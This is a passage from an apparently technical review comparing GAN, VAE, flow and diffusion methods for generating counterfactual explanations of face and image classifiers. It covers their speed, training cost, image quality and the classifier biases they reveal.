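| CLEAR | VAE and flow model, unless public ones suit the data | Nothing | 20 steps |

FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals for 128-by-128 face images in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each. Training its predictor on CelebA took 20.4 hours on four GPUs, but the same predictor works for every classifier of those faces. CLEAR needed no new training, and in a separate test on larger face images it ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME.

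Once trained, a conditional GAN is faster than the newer methods. At the speed Zhao measured on images of characters, it would generate 1,000 counterfactuals in five seconds. But the newer methods have weakened the case for training one. If training takes two days, a conditional GAN saves time over the plain StyleGAN search after about 1,800 images. It saves time over FiRe only after about 450,000, not counting FiRe's own training time. These are rough estimates because the image sizes and hardware differ. A conditional GAN now makes most sense when users need an immediate answer about a classifier that rarely changes.

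### Where GAN and VAE codes remain in use

The newer methods still use VAEs as components. The autoencoder in CLEAR compresses a 256-by-256 colour image of about 200,000 values into a grid of 4,096 values, so every later step takes less computation.

Some researchers still search a GAN's latent space directly because it is simple. Goldwasser and Hooker designed their 2025 method, Counterfactual Attacks, to be easy to implement, and did not benchmark it broadly against others. It uses plain gradient ascent and an off-the-shelf StyleGAN3, which took three days on four GPUs to fine-tune for CelebA. Because the latent codes are short, the method's feature scores also take little computation. Goldwasser and Hooker fit logistic regressions to the codes of 10,000 faces instead of training a neural network for every attribute. When they averaged the scores over 100 counterfactuals per classifier,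 makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows stood out for age, attractiveness and gender.

This method still has the old weaknesses. Some reconstructions changed a person's profile, eyes or hair before the search began. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the hair became much shorter, but none of the scores measured this change because CelebA has no label for hair length.

Short codes also allow calculations that are harder on whole images. Lenkiewicz and colleagues use a normalizing flow to estimate the density of the target class's codes, and add a term to the search that moves the new code to where this density is higher. On CelebA, their counterfactuals had a slightly better LPIPS than Clarity's (0.21 against 0.244) but a worse FID (124.27 against 105.01). They leave a comparison with diffusion methods to future work. Two other 2026 methods use StyleGAN for similar reasons. Perceptual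 Counterfactual Geodesics optimizes a whole path, which requires a smooth latent space, and *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* exchanges parts of codes between medical scans.

Diffusion and flow models preserve identity and background much better than GAN and VAE traversals, and most don't need a new generator for each classifier. But DiME still redraws pendants and hands inexactly, and in CLEAR's tests it changed none of the predictions on ImageNet pairs such as sorrel horses and zebras. Schrodi and colleagues warn that general-purpose diffusion models may do badly on specialised images such as medical scans.

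The generator also still influences the counterfactuals. Schrodi and colleagues found that DVCE, a diffusion method that also uses an adversarially trained classifier, produced very similar images when they removed the target classifier. Their own method added glasses to make a face look older to an age classifier, the same association that Liu and colleagues had found with a GAN in 2019. To check that the classifier really used glasses, they had to add or remove them separately with an image-editing model. Across 100 faces, adding glasses to young people moved the classifier's output 7.6% towards "old", and removing them from old people moved it 8.7% towards "young".
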